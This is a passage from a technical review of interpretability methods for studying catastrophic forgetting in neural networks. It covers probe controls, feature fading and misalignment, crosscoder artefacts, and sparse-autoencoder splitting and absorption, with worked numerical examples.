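Suppose a latent responds to birds in flight. Among 5,000 test images, it fires on 400 of the 1,000 birds and on nothing else. A later network no longer encodes flight but still separates birds from the other four classes. A class-balanced probe on that network would flag every bird, correctly classifying all 400 "on" images and 87% of the "off" images. Its balanced accuracy would be 93.5% and its F1 0.57, both higher than the scores of latents 14 and 677, even though the network no longer distinguishes flying birds from other birds.

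*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) handles a similar confound in language models. Its probes predict whether a hidden state will lead to a correct answer, but success also depends on the state's position in the chain of reasoning, so one of its controls shuffles the labels only among states at the same position. For two language models, the real probes scored higher than this control by an average of 0.284 and 0.263 on AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

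For latents, the same idea suggests this procedure:

1. Train the probe on the real on/off labels and measure its balanced accuracy on test images.
2. Shuffle the labels among all images, retrain and rescore the probe, and repeat this many times.
3. Do the same again, but shuffle the labels only among images of the same class.

A latent should count as decodable only if the real probe clearly beats the probes from step 2. If it beats those but not the ones from step 3, the later activations predict the latent only through the image's class. If it beats both, the activations also distinguish images within a class, which is the fine-grained information that latents are meant to reveal. A latent that fires on every bird and nothing else cannot pass step 3, because shuffling identical labels changes nothing. This is appropriate because such a latent adds no information beyond class accuracy.

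The number of shuffles needed depends on how many latents a researcher tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which argues for testing interpretability results against null models, notes that n shuffles give a p-value no lower than 1/(n + 1). Twenty shuffles are therefore enough to reach the usual 0.05 level for one latent. But with 30 latents, one or two would pass at that level by chance. Dividing the level by 30 corrects for this but requires at least 599 shuffles per latent.

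A p-value shows that a signal exists, but not how large it is. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) measures the size of an improvement by the share of the control's error that the real probe removes:

1 − (error of the real probe / error of the control probe).

The study uses this score for numerical predictions, but it works equally well with balanced accuracy. Against a control at 0.50, latent 14 would score 1 − 0.12/0.50 = 0.76, and latent 677 would score 0.50. In the birds-in-flight example, a probe with a balanced accuracy of 0.96 would score 0.92 against guessing but about 0.38 against the class-based control of 0.935.

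A latent that fails the test may still be encoded in the later activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, treats low selectivity as inconclusive about what a probe has used, not as evidence that a representation lacks the property. Researchers could check the test's sensitivity by training the same kind of probe on the original activations h_t(x), where an almost linear rule determines the label. If the probe scores 0.98 there and 0.51 on the later activations, "lost to a linear probe" is a reasonable description. If it scores only 0.60 on the original activations, the probe had too little data to show whether the latent was lost.

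### Readable does not mean remembered

A shuffled-label control rules out chance as the explanation for a probe's accuracy, but a probe can beat that control by using patterns that the network never learned from the old task. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), a study of removing classes from trained models, includes a ResNet-18 trained without one CIFAR-10 class. Its classifier never gave the right answer for that class, yet a linear probe on its activations recognised 45% of the class's images, compared with 98% for a network trained on all ten classes.

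Hess and colleagues therefore measure forgetting relative to what the network gained from a task:

relative forgetting = (score after the task − score now) / (score after the task − score before the task).

Suppose probes for a set of latents average 0.78 before the network trains on a task, 0.98 right after and 0.82 several tasks later. Relative forgetting is 0.16/0.20, so 80% of the gain has disappeared, even though 0.82 is still a fairly high score. Hess and colleagues measured class accuracy and found that plain fine-tuning erased nearly all of the gain on every task except the first few. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) repeated the experiment with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, and probe accuracy on the fifth task again fell quickly to its level before training on that task.

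For the first task, the "before" network is untrained, so much of what looks like memory of that task can come from training on later tasks. A comparison network that skips the first task, as described earlier, is a stricter baseline.

### Information that is present, readable or used

"Lost" can describe information that is no longer present, that a linear readout can't use, or that the model doesn't use, and each claim needs different evidence.

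Presence is a very weak condition. Pimentel and colleagues point out that if every sentence produces different activations, an ideal decoder could reconstruct the sentence from them, so the activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. Likewise, if no two images produce identical later activations, those activations determine the image, and the old network could compute the latent's state from that image. Almost no latent is therefore lost in this strict sense. Pimentel and colleagues suggest that researchers study how easily a probe can extract information, but they offer no measure of it.

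A linear probe tests whether information is easy to extract in one sense, which is that a linear function can recover it. Suppose penguins produce the activation (1, 0) or (0, 1), and other images produce (0, 0) or (1, 1). The information is present, since an image shows a penguin whenever exactly one of the two values is 1, but no straight line separates the two groups, so a linear probe can't recover it reliably. Filus and colleagues limit their claims to linear readouts because the classifier at the end of the network is also linear.

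Even a perfect linear probe doesn't show that the model uses the information. If only the second neuron distinguishes penguins and the classifier gives that neuron a weight of zero, a probe can read the penguin pattern, but the pattern has no effect on the output. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists this as a separate kind of error, in which researchers cite a concept's linear decodability as evidence that the network computes it.

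### Class probes before and after translation

Filus and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict the image's class, one set on the raw activations h_t(x) and the other on the SAE's latents. They trained both sets at stage t and then froze them, whereas *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* describes fitting a new probe at each stage. A frozen probe loses accuracy when the features move, even if no information disappears.

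On the two-task sequences, the frozen probes lost the most accuracy under SGD and EWC. Translating the later activations restored most of the accuracy, but it recovered completely only under LwF. Over ten tasks, the accuracy of the raw-activation probes under SGD and EWC soon fell to slightly above zero (guessing among 20 classes would give 5%). Accuracy stayed much higher under DER++ and LwF, where the latent-based probes declined more slowly than the raw-activation ones. Translation kept accuracy nearly constant under LwF, but restored less under the other three strategies as more tasks followed.

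Filus and colleagues conclude from the incomplete recovery that linear misalignment can't explain all of the damage and that some task information is partly lost. The first conclusion holds only for the particular map they fitted. A frozen probe applied after a linear map is a linear classifier of the later activations, but it may not be the best one, because the map can blur a weak direction that separates two classes. A new class probe trained on the later activations would show whether another linear readout could recover the missing accuracy. If the new probe also fell short, the case for a real loss would be much stronger.

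LwF's complete recovery is easier to interpret, because it shows that a linear readout can still separate the old classes as well as before. It doesn't show that every latent has returned, since a few latents that closely follow the classes could be enough for an accurate class probe.

### Preserved outputs and preserved latents

The latent probe results are consistent with Filus and colleagues' conclusion that DER++ mainly preserves a network's outputs, while LwF and EWC better preserve its latents. However, the contrast doesn't hold on two-task CIFAR-10, because LwF also lost less accuracy on the first task than DER++ did.

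A network can preserve its outputs while its latents change because its classifier depends on few directions. A linear classifier choosing among five classes uses only the differences between their scores, which depend on four directions in the activation space. In a layer with 512 dimensions, activations can change in the other 508 without affecting the predicted class. DER++ constrains only the outputs, which protects the class directions but lets the representations of patterns like fur or grass change.

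The class probes support this explanation. Over ten tasks, the frozen probes applied without translation worked better under DER++ than under LwF, so DER++ seems to keep the class directions roughly in place. Gu and colleagues also found that classes remain easy to separate linearly in a network trained with DER++.

EWC shows the opposite pattern. Its latents were comparatively easy to decode, but it lost about as much accuracy on the first CIFAR-10 task as SGD did. New probes could find patterns that the network's own classifier no longer turned into correct answers.

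But LwF and EWC may keep their latents decodable for different reasons. Hess and colleagues found task-specific memory under LwF but not under simple replay or Memory Aware Synapses (MAS), which, like EWC, penalises changes to important weights. MAS also limited what the network learned. Right after each task, probe accuracy averaged 79.2% under MAS, compared with 85.2% under LwF and 86.0% under plain fine-tuning. If EWC behaves like MAS, its decodable latents may mostly reflect general patterns that a network could learn from any of the tasks.

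## Faded features and misread features

Probes and translation maps can show that a later network still encodes a pattern, but not how the encoding has changed. Masip and colleagues describe forgetting in terms of that change. They use the linear representation hypothesis, in which a layer represents feature i with a vector φᵢ. The vector's direction is where the layer encodes the feature, and its length ‖φᵢ‖ is how strongly the layer encodes it.

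### Rotation, scaling and capacity

Further training can rotate a feature vector, which changes its direction, or scale it, which changes its length. This can harm the feature in three ways:

- Overlap: the vector rotates towards another feature vector, so the two features interfere with each other.
- Fading: the vector gets shorter. At length zero, the feature has vanished from the layer.
- Readout misalignment: the vector rotates or changes length, but later layers or the classifier still read the layer in the old way.

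Retraining the readout can, in principle, correct a misalignment. Masip and colleagues regard overlap and fading as more serious because both can reduce a feature's allocated capacity, a measure of how exclusively the layer encodes it:

Cᵢ = (φᵢ·φᵢ)² / Σⱼ (φᵢ·φⱼ)²

The sum runs over all features, including i itself. Cᵢ is 1 if φᵢ is at right angles to every other feature vector, and 0 by definition if the feature has vanished.

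Suppose a layer with two neurons encodes asphalt as (1, 0) and wheels as (0.6, 0.8). Their dot product is 0.6, so asphalt has a capacity of 1 / (1 + 0.36), or 0.74. If the asphalt vector shrinks to (0.2, 0), its capacity falls to 0.0016 / (0.0016 + 0.0144) = 0.10, while the capacity of wheels rises from 0.74 to 0.99. If both vectors shrink by the same factor, neither capacity changes. Fading therefore reduces a feature's capacity only when the feature becomes weaker relative to others it overlaps with.

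### The feature-reader model

To find out when a new task changes a feature vector, Masip and colleagues analyse a simplified network, the feature-reader model. It receives the feature strengths fⱼ of each image directly, encodes them with the feature vectors and predicts the label with a probe w:

ŷ = w·(Σⱼ fⱼφⱼ) = Σⱼ γⱼfⱼ, where γⱼ = w·φⱼ.

The alignment γⱼ is how strongly the probe relies on feature j. After learning task A, the model trains on task B with a new probe and the squared loss ½(ŷ − y)². The average change in a feature vector at each step is

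Δφᵢ = −η (Σⱼ γⱼsᵢⱼ − βᵢ) w.

Here η is the learning rate, sᵢⱼ is the average of fᵢfⱼ over the images of task B, and βᵢ is the average of yfᵢ. Masip and colleagues call βᵢ the feature's contribution, since it measures how well the feature predicts the label. The bracket equals the average of (ŷ − y)fᵢ, which is the prediction error weighted by how strongly the feature is present. Training moves the vector along the new probe's direction to reduce that error.

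In the best case, the two tasks share no features. A feature from task A is then absent from every image of task B, so fᵢ is always 0, the bracket is 0 and the vector doesn't change. However, weight decay, a common training option that continually shrinks all weights, can still make unused features fade.

The worst case in the analysis is a feature that the tasks share but that affects their labels in opposite ways. For example, asphalt might indicate a positive label in task A and a negative one in task B. If the new probe also relies on features that often appear with asphalt and predict a positive label, the errors on these images are large, and training moves the asphalt vector far.

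A feature can also appear in task B without helping to predict the labels. Suppose a grass feature has the vector (1, 0) and is present at strength 1 in every image, while half the labels are +1 and half are −1, so its contribution is 0. If the new probe is (0.6, 0.8), grass adds an unwanted 0.6 to every prediction. With the probe held fixed and no other features involved, training moves the grass vector to (0.64, −0.48), which gives an output of 0 on the new probe. The vector has shrunk to a length of 0.8 and turned by 37°, and its output on a task A probe of (1, 0) has fallen from 1 to 0.64. The same update rule has therefore caused both fading and misalignment.

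If a second probe pointed in another direction and grass were irrelevant to its labels too, grass would vanish from this two-neuron layer, because only the zero vector is orthogonal to both probes. Masip and colleagues used this reasoning to predict that more probes would cause more forgetting, and their experiments confirmed it.

### Forgetting with known features

The experiments encoded 80 features in 20 dimensions and used five regression tasks in sequence, with five probes per task. Each feature was absent from 90% of the samples, so about eight were present at once. Masip and colleagues measured forgetting as the relative drop in performance on earlier tasks, averaged over five random seeds.

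When tasks had no features in common, forgetting was close to zero. When they shared all features, forgetting depended on what those features predicted in the new task. It was 0.21 if the features' contributions stayed the same, 0.33 if they were reversed, and 0.36 if the features became uninformative. The gap between 0.33 and 0.36 is small, but it suggests that irrelevance can be at least as harmful as conflict, which is the worst case in the analysis. Masip and colleagues suggest that nothing in training pushes the network to preserve an uninformative feature.

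With identical contributions, the original linear probes lost 21% but new ones lost almost nothing, so nearly all of the loss in this case was a readout problem. The feature vectors had grown about 44% longer, which made the original probes' outputs too high. This error matters in regression, where the exact value counts, but would matter less in classification, because multiplying all class scores by the same factor doesn't change which is highest.

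When the contributions were reversed, the vectors again grew by about 44%, but new probes still lost 16%. The features had moved relative to one another in a way that no linear readout could fully correct. A layer can therefore encode features more strongly while making them harder to separate.

Depth also increased forgetting. Masip and colleagues added more linear layers to the encoder, so the deeper model could represent only the same linear functions. With shared but uninformative features, the deeper encoders lost most of their feature capacity. Even tasks with no features in common now interfered somewhat, because every feature vector depended on weights shared by all features.

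Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*, also used artificial data with known features, but replayed old samples during training. They tracked each feature vector's length, R, and its overlap with the others, S, which is the sum of the squared projections of the other vectors onto its direction. They then fitted an equation for how R changes over time. Weak features with high overlap faded the most, while strong features were more resistant, even when their overlap was high.

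The two quantities determine allocated capacity, C = R² / (R² + S). The result therefore suggests that features with low capacity are the most likely to lose more of it, so fading may reinforce itself. However, this result comes from a flexible curve fitted to a toy model, and real networks may behave differently.

### Estimating feature vectors with a crosscoder

To estimate the feature vectors of a trained network, Masip and colleagues use a crosscoder. It computes the shared code z and the reconstruction ĥₜ of each stage's activation hₜ as follows:

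z(x) = g(Σₜ Eₜhₜ(x) + c)

ĥₜ(x) = Dₜz(x) + bₜ

Eₜ and Dₜ are the encoder and decoder matrices for stage t, c and bₜ are offsets, and g keeps only the largest latents. Column k of Dₜ is the feature vector of latent k at that stage. The crosscoder gives an image the same code at every stage, so if the layer encodes wheels half as strongly after task 3, the crosscoder can represent this only by halving the length of the wheel latent's decoder vector.

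Only relative changes in this length are meaningful, because doubling a latent's activations and halving all its decoder vectors leaves the reconstruction the same. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), which applies a crosscoder to the training of language models, therefore interprets the shape of a latent's length curve but not its height. Allocated capacity calculated directly from the decoder vectors would also be partly arbitrary, because it depends on how long each latent's vector is relative to the others. To measure overlap, Masip and colleagues set all vectors to length 1 before calculating capacity, and track length separately.

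### A vision transformer on five tasks

Masip and colleagues applied this method to a six-layer vision transformer with 128-dimensional activations. They trained it by plain fine-tuning on five two-class tasks from CIFAR-10: dog and truck, cat and automobile, horse and bird, frog and deer, and airplane and ship. Each task had its own classifier. They repeated the training with four random seeds. They used no weight decay, so weight decay cannot explain any fading.

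Crosscoders were trained after the last task on the outputs of the first, fourth and last blocks, with 192 latents, six active at a time. The five latents with the highest importance were then selected for each task. Importance is defined as contribution times alignment (βγ). The selected latents help predict the label, and the task's classifier also relies on them.

In the last block, accuracy on old tasks fell while normalised capacity stayed largely stable, which suggests that increased overlap was not the main problem. The decoder vectors of important latents grew longer while the network trained on their task, then shrank as it learned later ones. The exception was after the second task, when the vectors of the first task's latents grew. Both tasks contrast an animal with a road vehicle, and their latents made similar contributions. Alignment with the old classifiers also fell, but Masip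 and colleagues attribute this mainly to the shorter vectors, not to rotation.

The method of selecting latents could produce part of this rise and fall. Alignment depends on the length of the decoder vector, so selecting for high importance scores favours latents whose vectors happen to be long at that stage. These vectors would tend to be shorter at other stages even if lengths only fluctuated at random. Selecting latents by contribution alone would avoid this, because contribution depends on the labels and the shared code but not on the decoder.

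To separate fading from misalignment, Masip and colleagues built a new classifier for each task from the current decoder vectors, weighting each latent by its original importance. If the features had only rotated, this classifier should have restored accuracy. It restored accuracy on the first task but barely helped on the others, so the researchers concluded that fading was the dominant cause of forgetting.

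The rebuilt classifier is a poor readout for faded features. It reads each feature along that feature's own decoder vector, so a feature whose vector has shrunk to half its length contributes only a quarter as much, because the signal and the readout vector are both halved. It also doesn't correct for interference between overlapping features. A new linear probe trained on old images could correct for both the shrinkage and the interference, so the rebuilt classifier's failure doesn't show that the information couldn't be recovered linearly.

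The two earlier blocks gained capacity as the network learned more tasks, and their feature vectors grew longer. Masip and colleagues present this result as tentative because previous studies found that early layers stay stable and that forgetting occurs mainly in the last ones. Latents in the last block and a middle one both responded to flat surfaces such as floors, but this pattern seemed to fade in the last block while remaining important in the middle one. If this is common, a later network could perhaps restore a faded feature from an earlier layer.

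Masip and colleagues repeated the experiment in a class-incremental setting, where all classes share one classifier. Vector lengths and alignment fell less sharply than before, but normalised capacity was more sensitive to new tasks, which suggests more overlap. One possible reason, based on their analysis, is that with a shared classifier every image from the new task is also a negative example for the old classes, so training pushes its features away from the old classes' readouts. With cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, this pressure is strong only for images that the network might confuse with an old class.

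Many of the important latents responded to backgrounds, such as asphalt in the last block and grass in the fourth. They remained active on images from later tasks, where their contribution to the labels changed, which matches the harmful cases in the feature-reader model. If an asphalt latent that helped separate trucks from dogs fades, the network has lost a shortcut but may still encode trucks. The activation maps may also overstate the role of these latents, because they show which image patches activate a latent, while the classifier uses only a separate summary token.

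### Crosscoder artefacts

A crosscoder can also make a latent seem to fade when the network hasn't changed that much. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, identified two such artefacts in crosscoders trained with an L1 penalty, which adds the following to the loss:

λ Σₖ zₖ(x) Σₜ ‖dₖₜ‖,

where dₖₜ is the decoder vector of latent k at stage t.

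The sparsity penalty favours short decoder vectors and can reduce a weak one to zero even though the pattern is still present, an error called Complete Shrinkage. If a latent always activates at strength 1 and the reconstruction error is squared, a penalty with λ = 0.2 would shorten every decoder vector by 0.1. A feature whose true length fell from 1 to 0.3 would appear to fall from 0.9 to 0.2, and one that fell to 0.1 would appear to have vanished.

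In Latent Decoupling, different latents represent the same pattern at different stages. One latent might represent asphalt after tasks 1 and 2, and another after tasks 3 to 5. The first would appear to fade and the second would appear to be new, although the network encoded asphalt throughout. The penalty does not prevent this, because it is the same for two latents with one vector each as for one latent with both vectors.

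Minder and colleagues developed a test called Latent Scaling to detect these artefacts. They take a latent that seems to exist in only one model and find the multiple of its contribution that best fits the other model's activations. They then divide this by the corresponding multiple for the model that has the latent. A ratio near 0 means the pattern is specific to one model, while a ratio near 1 means both have it equally. They detect shrinkage by applying the test to the reconstruction error, and decoupling by applying it to the reconstruction.

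In a comparison of the base and chat versions of the language model Gemma-2-2B, the L1 crosscoder found 3,176 latents that seemed to exist only in the chat version, but most failed the test. A BatchTopK crosscoder largely avoided both problems. It has no penalty on vector length, and it discourages decoupling because two latents for one pattern use up two of the limited number that can be active.

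Masip and colleagues' crosscoders combine both approaches by limiting active latents to six and penalizing decoder length. The limit should reduce decoupling, and shrinkage may also have been slight because the penalty's maximum coefficient was only 0.001. Latent Scaling could check this. If a faded latent's fitted multiple fell less between stages than its decoder length did, the crosscoder has exaggerated the fading.

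Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Delta-Crosscoder* that crosscoders favour patterns that all models share, even when BatchTopK replaces the penalty, because rare differences contribute little to the reconstruction error. Their evidence comes from language models fine-tuned on narrow topics, where the changes are much smaller than those caused by learning new image classes. But a similar bias could affect the vision transformer, where the dictionary has only 192 latents for the 640 activation dimensions of the five stages combined. A feature that existed only after the first task might not get its own latent, and the crosscoder would then not record its disappearance.

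Some remedies reserve part of the dictionary for shared patterns. One method in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) gives 10% of the latents the same decoder vector in both models, leaving the rest free to capture differences. This helps find features that only one model has, but it would not help measure fading, because a tied latent's decoder vector has the same length in both models.

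Decoder length may also be a poor guide to a feature's importance. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compares training stages by estimating how much each latent contributes to a correct answer at each stage. A feature could fade in decoder length but contribute just as much if later layers learned to amplify it.

Masip and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested how much their conclusions depend on the particular crosscoder. They trained one crosscoder for each network seed, so differences between the four runs could come from the networks or from the crosscoders. Training several crosscoders on the same network would show how much the measured fading varies from one crosscoder to another.

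### Can a linear readout recover a faded feature?

A feature that has really faded may still be readable. Masip and colleagues state that a perfect linear readout is possible only if a feature's vector is orthogonal to all the others, but the example of asphalt and wheels contradicts this.

An image with asphalt at strength f₁ and wheels at strength f₂ produces the activation (f₁ + 0.6f₂, 0.8f₂). The readout vector (1, −0.75) recovers the strength of asphalt, since f₁ + 0.6f₂ − 0.6f₂ = f₁. After asphalt fades to (0.2, 0), the readout vector (5, −3.75) also returns f₁. Both readouts are exact, even though the two feature vectors are not orthogonal and the capacity of asphalt has dropped from 0.74 to 0.10.

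The claim is correct for one particular readout, which takes the dot product with the feature's own vector and divides it by the vector's squared length. For asphalt, this readout returns f₁ + 0.6f₂ before fading and f₁ + 3f₂ afterwards. Allocated capacity is 1 / (1 + 0.6²) before fading and 1 / (1 + 3²) afterwards, so it measures the interference in this readout. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) calls a readout along the feature's own direction a matched filter.

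A general linear readout can recover a feature exactly whenever the feature's vector is not a weighted sum of the others. This holds for every feature if the vectors are linearly independent, even if they aren't orthogonal. With more features than dimensions, the vectors can't all be linearly independent, so at least some features have no exact linear readout.

Suppose the layer also encodes fur as (0, 1). A readout that ignores both wheels and fur must be the zero vector, so it can't detect asphalt. A linear readout can at best keep the average error small. The table shows how much of the variance in asphalt's strength such a readout can recover, assuming the features vary independently and by equal amounts.

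| Features in the layer | Length of asphalt vector | Capacity of asphalt | Variance recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asphalt, wheels | 1 | 0.74 | 100% |
| Asphalt, wheels | 0.2 | 0.10 | 100% |
| Asphalt, wheels, fur | 1 | 0.74 | 82% |
| Asphalt, wheels, fur | 0.2 | 0.10 | 15% |

Fading doesn't harm the best linear readout when there are two features, but it does great harm when there are three. Capacity is the same in both cases because fur is orthogonal to asphalt and adds nothing to the sum. Allocated capacity alone therefore doesn't determine how well a linear readout can recover a feature.

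Noise makes fading harmful even with only two features. Suppose each neuron has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The standard deviation of the noise in the readout is then 0.1 times the length of the readout vector. That length is 1.25 for (1, −0.75) and 6.25 for (5, −3.75), so the standard deviation rises from 0.125 before fading to 0.625 afterwards. With a cut-off halfway between 0 for absent and 1 for present, the error rate rises from about 1 in 30,000 to about 1 in 5. A trained network normally gives the same activation each time it processes an image, but variation from other patterns in the layer can have a similar effect.

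Approximate readouts can still recover far more features than a layer has dimensions, provided few are active at once. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish linear representation, where a layer encodes features as directions, from linear accessibility, where a linear readout can recover them. They prove that the number of features meeting both conditions can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that the number of neurons required grows almost with the square of the number of features active at once. These bounds cover every possible combination of active features, so average accuracy on real images may differ.

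These results describe what an ideal readout could do, but a network's next layer may not use that readout (*Adversarial Concept Search*, 2026).

### Fading and linear recovery

Filus and colleagues found that a linear translation map reactivates many seemingly deleted latents. Masip and colleagues found that fading dominates, and they consider lost capacity irrecoverable. Both findings could describe the same event, although they seem to conflict.

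If a frozen latent in the layer with asphalt and wheels computes ReLU(h₁ − 0.75h₂ − 0.5), it detects asphalt and does not respond to wheels. When asphalt is present at strength 1, the latent outputs 0.5 before fading and 0 afterwards, so it counts as seemingly deleted. The map from (h₁, h₂) to (5h₁ − 3h₂, h₂) turns the faded asphalt vector back into (1, 0) and leaves the wheels vector unchanged, so the latent outputs 0.5 again and counts as recovered. Masip and colleagues would record an 80% loss in length and a fall in capacity from 0.74 to 0.10, but Filus and colleagues would record a full recovery.

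The translation map could show which kind of change occurred. A map that only reverses a rotation preserves every vector's length, whereas one that reverses fading has to stretch some directions. The map in this example stretches one direction by a factor of almost 6. Filus and colleagues could calculate these factors, known as singular values, from the maps they have already fitted. Large values would suggest that many of their recovered latents had faded, although least-squares fitting limits the stretching when a faded signal is noisy.

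Their results for plain fine-tuning, the only strategy that Masip and colleagues used on the vision transformer, are also less favourable than their overall conclusion. Translation left some latents inactive and did not fully restore the accuracy of the class probes. Masip and colleagues often found in their synthetic experiments that new probes removed much of the apparent forgetting. For example, when tasks shared half of their features and the shared features were uninformative in the new task, forgetting was 0.26 with the original probes and 0.12 with new ones. Both studies therefore contain evidence of misreading and of real loss.

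The remaining difference may come from how many features share each layer's dimensions. The vision transformer has 128 dimensions per layer, while a standard ResNet-18 has 512 before its classifier. If both encode a similar number of features, more of them would overlap in the transformer, and fading would do more permanent damage there. To test this, researchers could fit a translation map and new class probes to the transformer's activations after the last task. If the map and probes restored most of the lost accuracy, the faded features would still be linearly readable, and the rebuilt classifier would have failed because it was a poor readout.

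## Whether latents are disentangled

The deletion ratio counts latents, but researchers want to know how many patterns a network has lost. The two numbers match only if every pattern has exactly one latent. Filus and colleagues claim only that their latents are "relatively disentangled", and other researchers have documented several ways in which SAEs fail to assign exactly one latent to each pattern.

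### What disentanglement requires

A latent is disentangled if it responds to only one pattern and no other latent responds to any part of that pattern. Adding the pattern to an image or removing it, with all else unchanged, should switch this latent on or off and affect no other latent. Changing anything else in the image should not affect this latent.

Sparsity and visual coherence don't guarantee that latents are disentangled. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that encodes three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might have one latent for each of these six features, so a blue square activates two latents. A larger SAE might have one latent for each of the nine combinations, so a blue square activates only one. The larger SAE's code is sparser, and every image that activates its blue-square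 latent shows a blue square. But it has no latent for blue alone, only three that each combine blue with a shape.

Statistical independence is a separate property that concerns how often patterns occur together in the data. Beaks and feathers are strongly correlated, but a network can encode them in separate directions, and an SAE can have a disentangled latent for each. Correlation makes such latents harder to learn, however. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together, no SAE can reliably separate them by reconstruction alone without further assumptions. One latent for both would reconstruct the activations equally well and give a sparser code.

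### Splitting and composition

When researchers train a larger SAE on the same activations, a broad latent often splits into several narrower ones. Leask and colleagues cite an example from language models in which a small SAE had one latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, and a larger SAE had three, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters.

Leask and colleagues tested whether SAEs find canonical units, a set of features that is unique, complete and atomic (impossible to divide further). They trained eight SAEs, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents, on the language model GPT-2 Small. To test completeness, they inserted latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the latent carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it got worse, the smaller SAE already represented that information, so the reconstruction included it twice.

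A latent's decoder direction predicted fairly well whether the latent would improve the reconstruction. Latents with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to every direction in the smaller SAE tended to improve it. The SAE with 768 latents was incomplete, since 657 of the 1,536 latents in the larger SAE, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close counterpart in it.

Researchers tested whether SAE latents are atomic by training a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of a large SAE. The meta-SAE represented each direction as a combination of about four of its own 2,304 latents. For example, the direction of a latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts that included scientists, famous people and Germany. A language model given only descriptions of the parts picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

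This is good evidence that many latents in large dictionaries combine simpler patterns. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so the Einstein latent may contain something its parts do not. The directions could also resemble each other because Einstein is related to science and Germany, even if the network does not build the Einstein direction from the others. Leask and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only two language models.

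Splitting can change a deletion ratio considerably. Suppose a network encodes seven patterns after the first task, and one of them, present in 24% of images, disappears during the second. The other six are stable and common enough to pass the 5% activity rule even if they split. We assume in the table that split latents divide a pattern's images equally.

| How the SAE represents the patterns | Active latents before | Deleted latents | Deletion ratio |
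|---|---|---|---|
| One latent per pattern | 7 | 1 | 14% |
| Vanished pattern split over four latents | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| Vanished pattern split over eight latents | 6 | 0 | 0% |
| One stable pattern split over four latents | 10 | 1 | 10% |

The network changes in the same way in every row. When four latents represent the vanished pattern, each fires on 6% of images and counts as active. When eight represent it, each fires on only 3%, so the activity rule excludes them all and the ratio no longer includes the loss.

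Composition has a similar effect. If the network in the colour example stops encoding blue, the six-latent SAE loses one latent (17%), while the nine-latent SAE loses three (33%), assuming each latent fires only if the network encodes both its colour and its shape.

Weighting latents by their share of the total squared activation would reduce this problem. If the seven patterns have equal shares, the vanished one accounts for 1/7 of the total however many latents represent it, provided no activity rule excludes them. The regained activation mass, which also measures strength, was similar across settings on the two-task sequences, whereas the regained count ratio was highest for LwF, followed by EWC. Their apparent advantage in recovery therefore depends partly on counting latents. Splitting or the 5% cut-off could explain the difference between the two measures.

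Klotz and colleagues found signs of splitting in vision when they matched latents to annotated attributes. For every SAE type they tested on CLIP embeddings, groups of up to three latents matched the annotations better than the best single latent. A group scores at least as well by construction, but the groups kept their advantage after the researchers subtracted the untrained SAE's score, which is better evidence of splitting. But an attribute such as "spotted breast" may cover several patterns that the network encodes separately, and then using several latents would be correct.

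Larger dictionaries also had a drawback in vision. On everyday scenes, the match with annotations improved as dictionaries grew, levelling off at around 512 to 1,024 latents. Beyond that size, the latents of TopK and BatchTopK SAEs responded less reliably when an image editor removed the object they supposedly represented. The latents of JumpReLU SAEs became less reliable only at 4,096 latents.

A dictionary can also be too small to give each pattern its own latent. Järve and colleagues found that latents in the deep layers of their vision transformer trained on ImageNet-1k responded to many classes, but latents were more selective on a dataset with ten broad classes. They suggest that 960 latents were too few for the 1,000 ImageNet classes, but they didn't test this by changing the dictionary size.

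### Absorption

Absorption, which Chanin and colleagues described in language models in 2024, leaves gaps in a general latent. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* recounts that a latent for words that start with L may fail to fire on "lion" because another latent responds to that word.

Sparsity encourages this. Suppose 30 of 100 images show furry animals, including 10 tigers. A layer with two neurons produces (1, 0) for the 20 other furry animals, (1, 1) for the tigers, which are also striped, and (0, 0) for everything else. A disentangled SAE would have a fur latent that reads the first neuron and a stripes latent that reads the second, and tigers would activate both.

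An SAE can reconstruct every image just as well with these two latents:

- fur: ReLU(h₁ − h₂), with the decoder direction (1, 0)
- tiger: ReLU(1.41 h₂), with the decoder direction (0.71, 0.71)

A tiger now activates only one latent, with a value of 1.41, whereas the disentangled SAE used two latents that added up to 2. Both an L1 penalty and a limit on active latents therefore favour this second solution. Its fur latent never fires on tigers, but a researcher who looked at that latent's top images would see only furry animals and probably not notice that tigers were missing.

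Suppose that after the second task, the network produces (1, 1) for all furry animals. It still encodes fur perfectly but no longer distinguishes tigers from other furry animals. The frozen fur latent is 1 − 1 = 0 for all of them, so it counts as seemingly deleted. The tiger latent fires on all 30, so it counts as retained. A researcher would wrongly conclude that the network had lost fur and kept tigers.

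Translation corrects half of this error. Since a third of the furry animals are tigers, the best linear map sends (1, 1) to (1, 0.33). The fur latent then has a value of 0.67 and counts as recovered, but the tiger latent still fires on every furry animal. In this example, absorption distorts the deletion ratio less after translation than before.

One proposed remedy is the Matryoshka SAE, which Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues introduced in 2025. It learns nested dictionaries, and each must reconstruct the activations without the extra latents in the larger ones. If a fur latent in the smallest dictionary doesn't fire on tigers, a tiger latent that exists only in a larger dictionary can't compensate in the smallest dictionary's reconstruction, so training encourages the fur latent to fire on tigers too.

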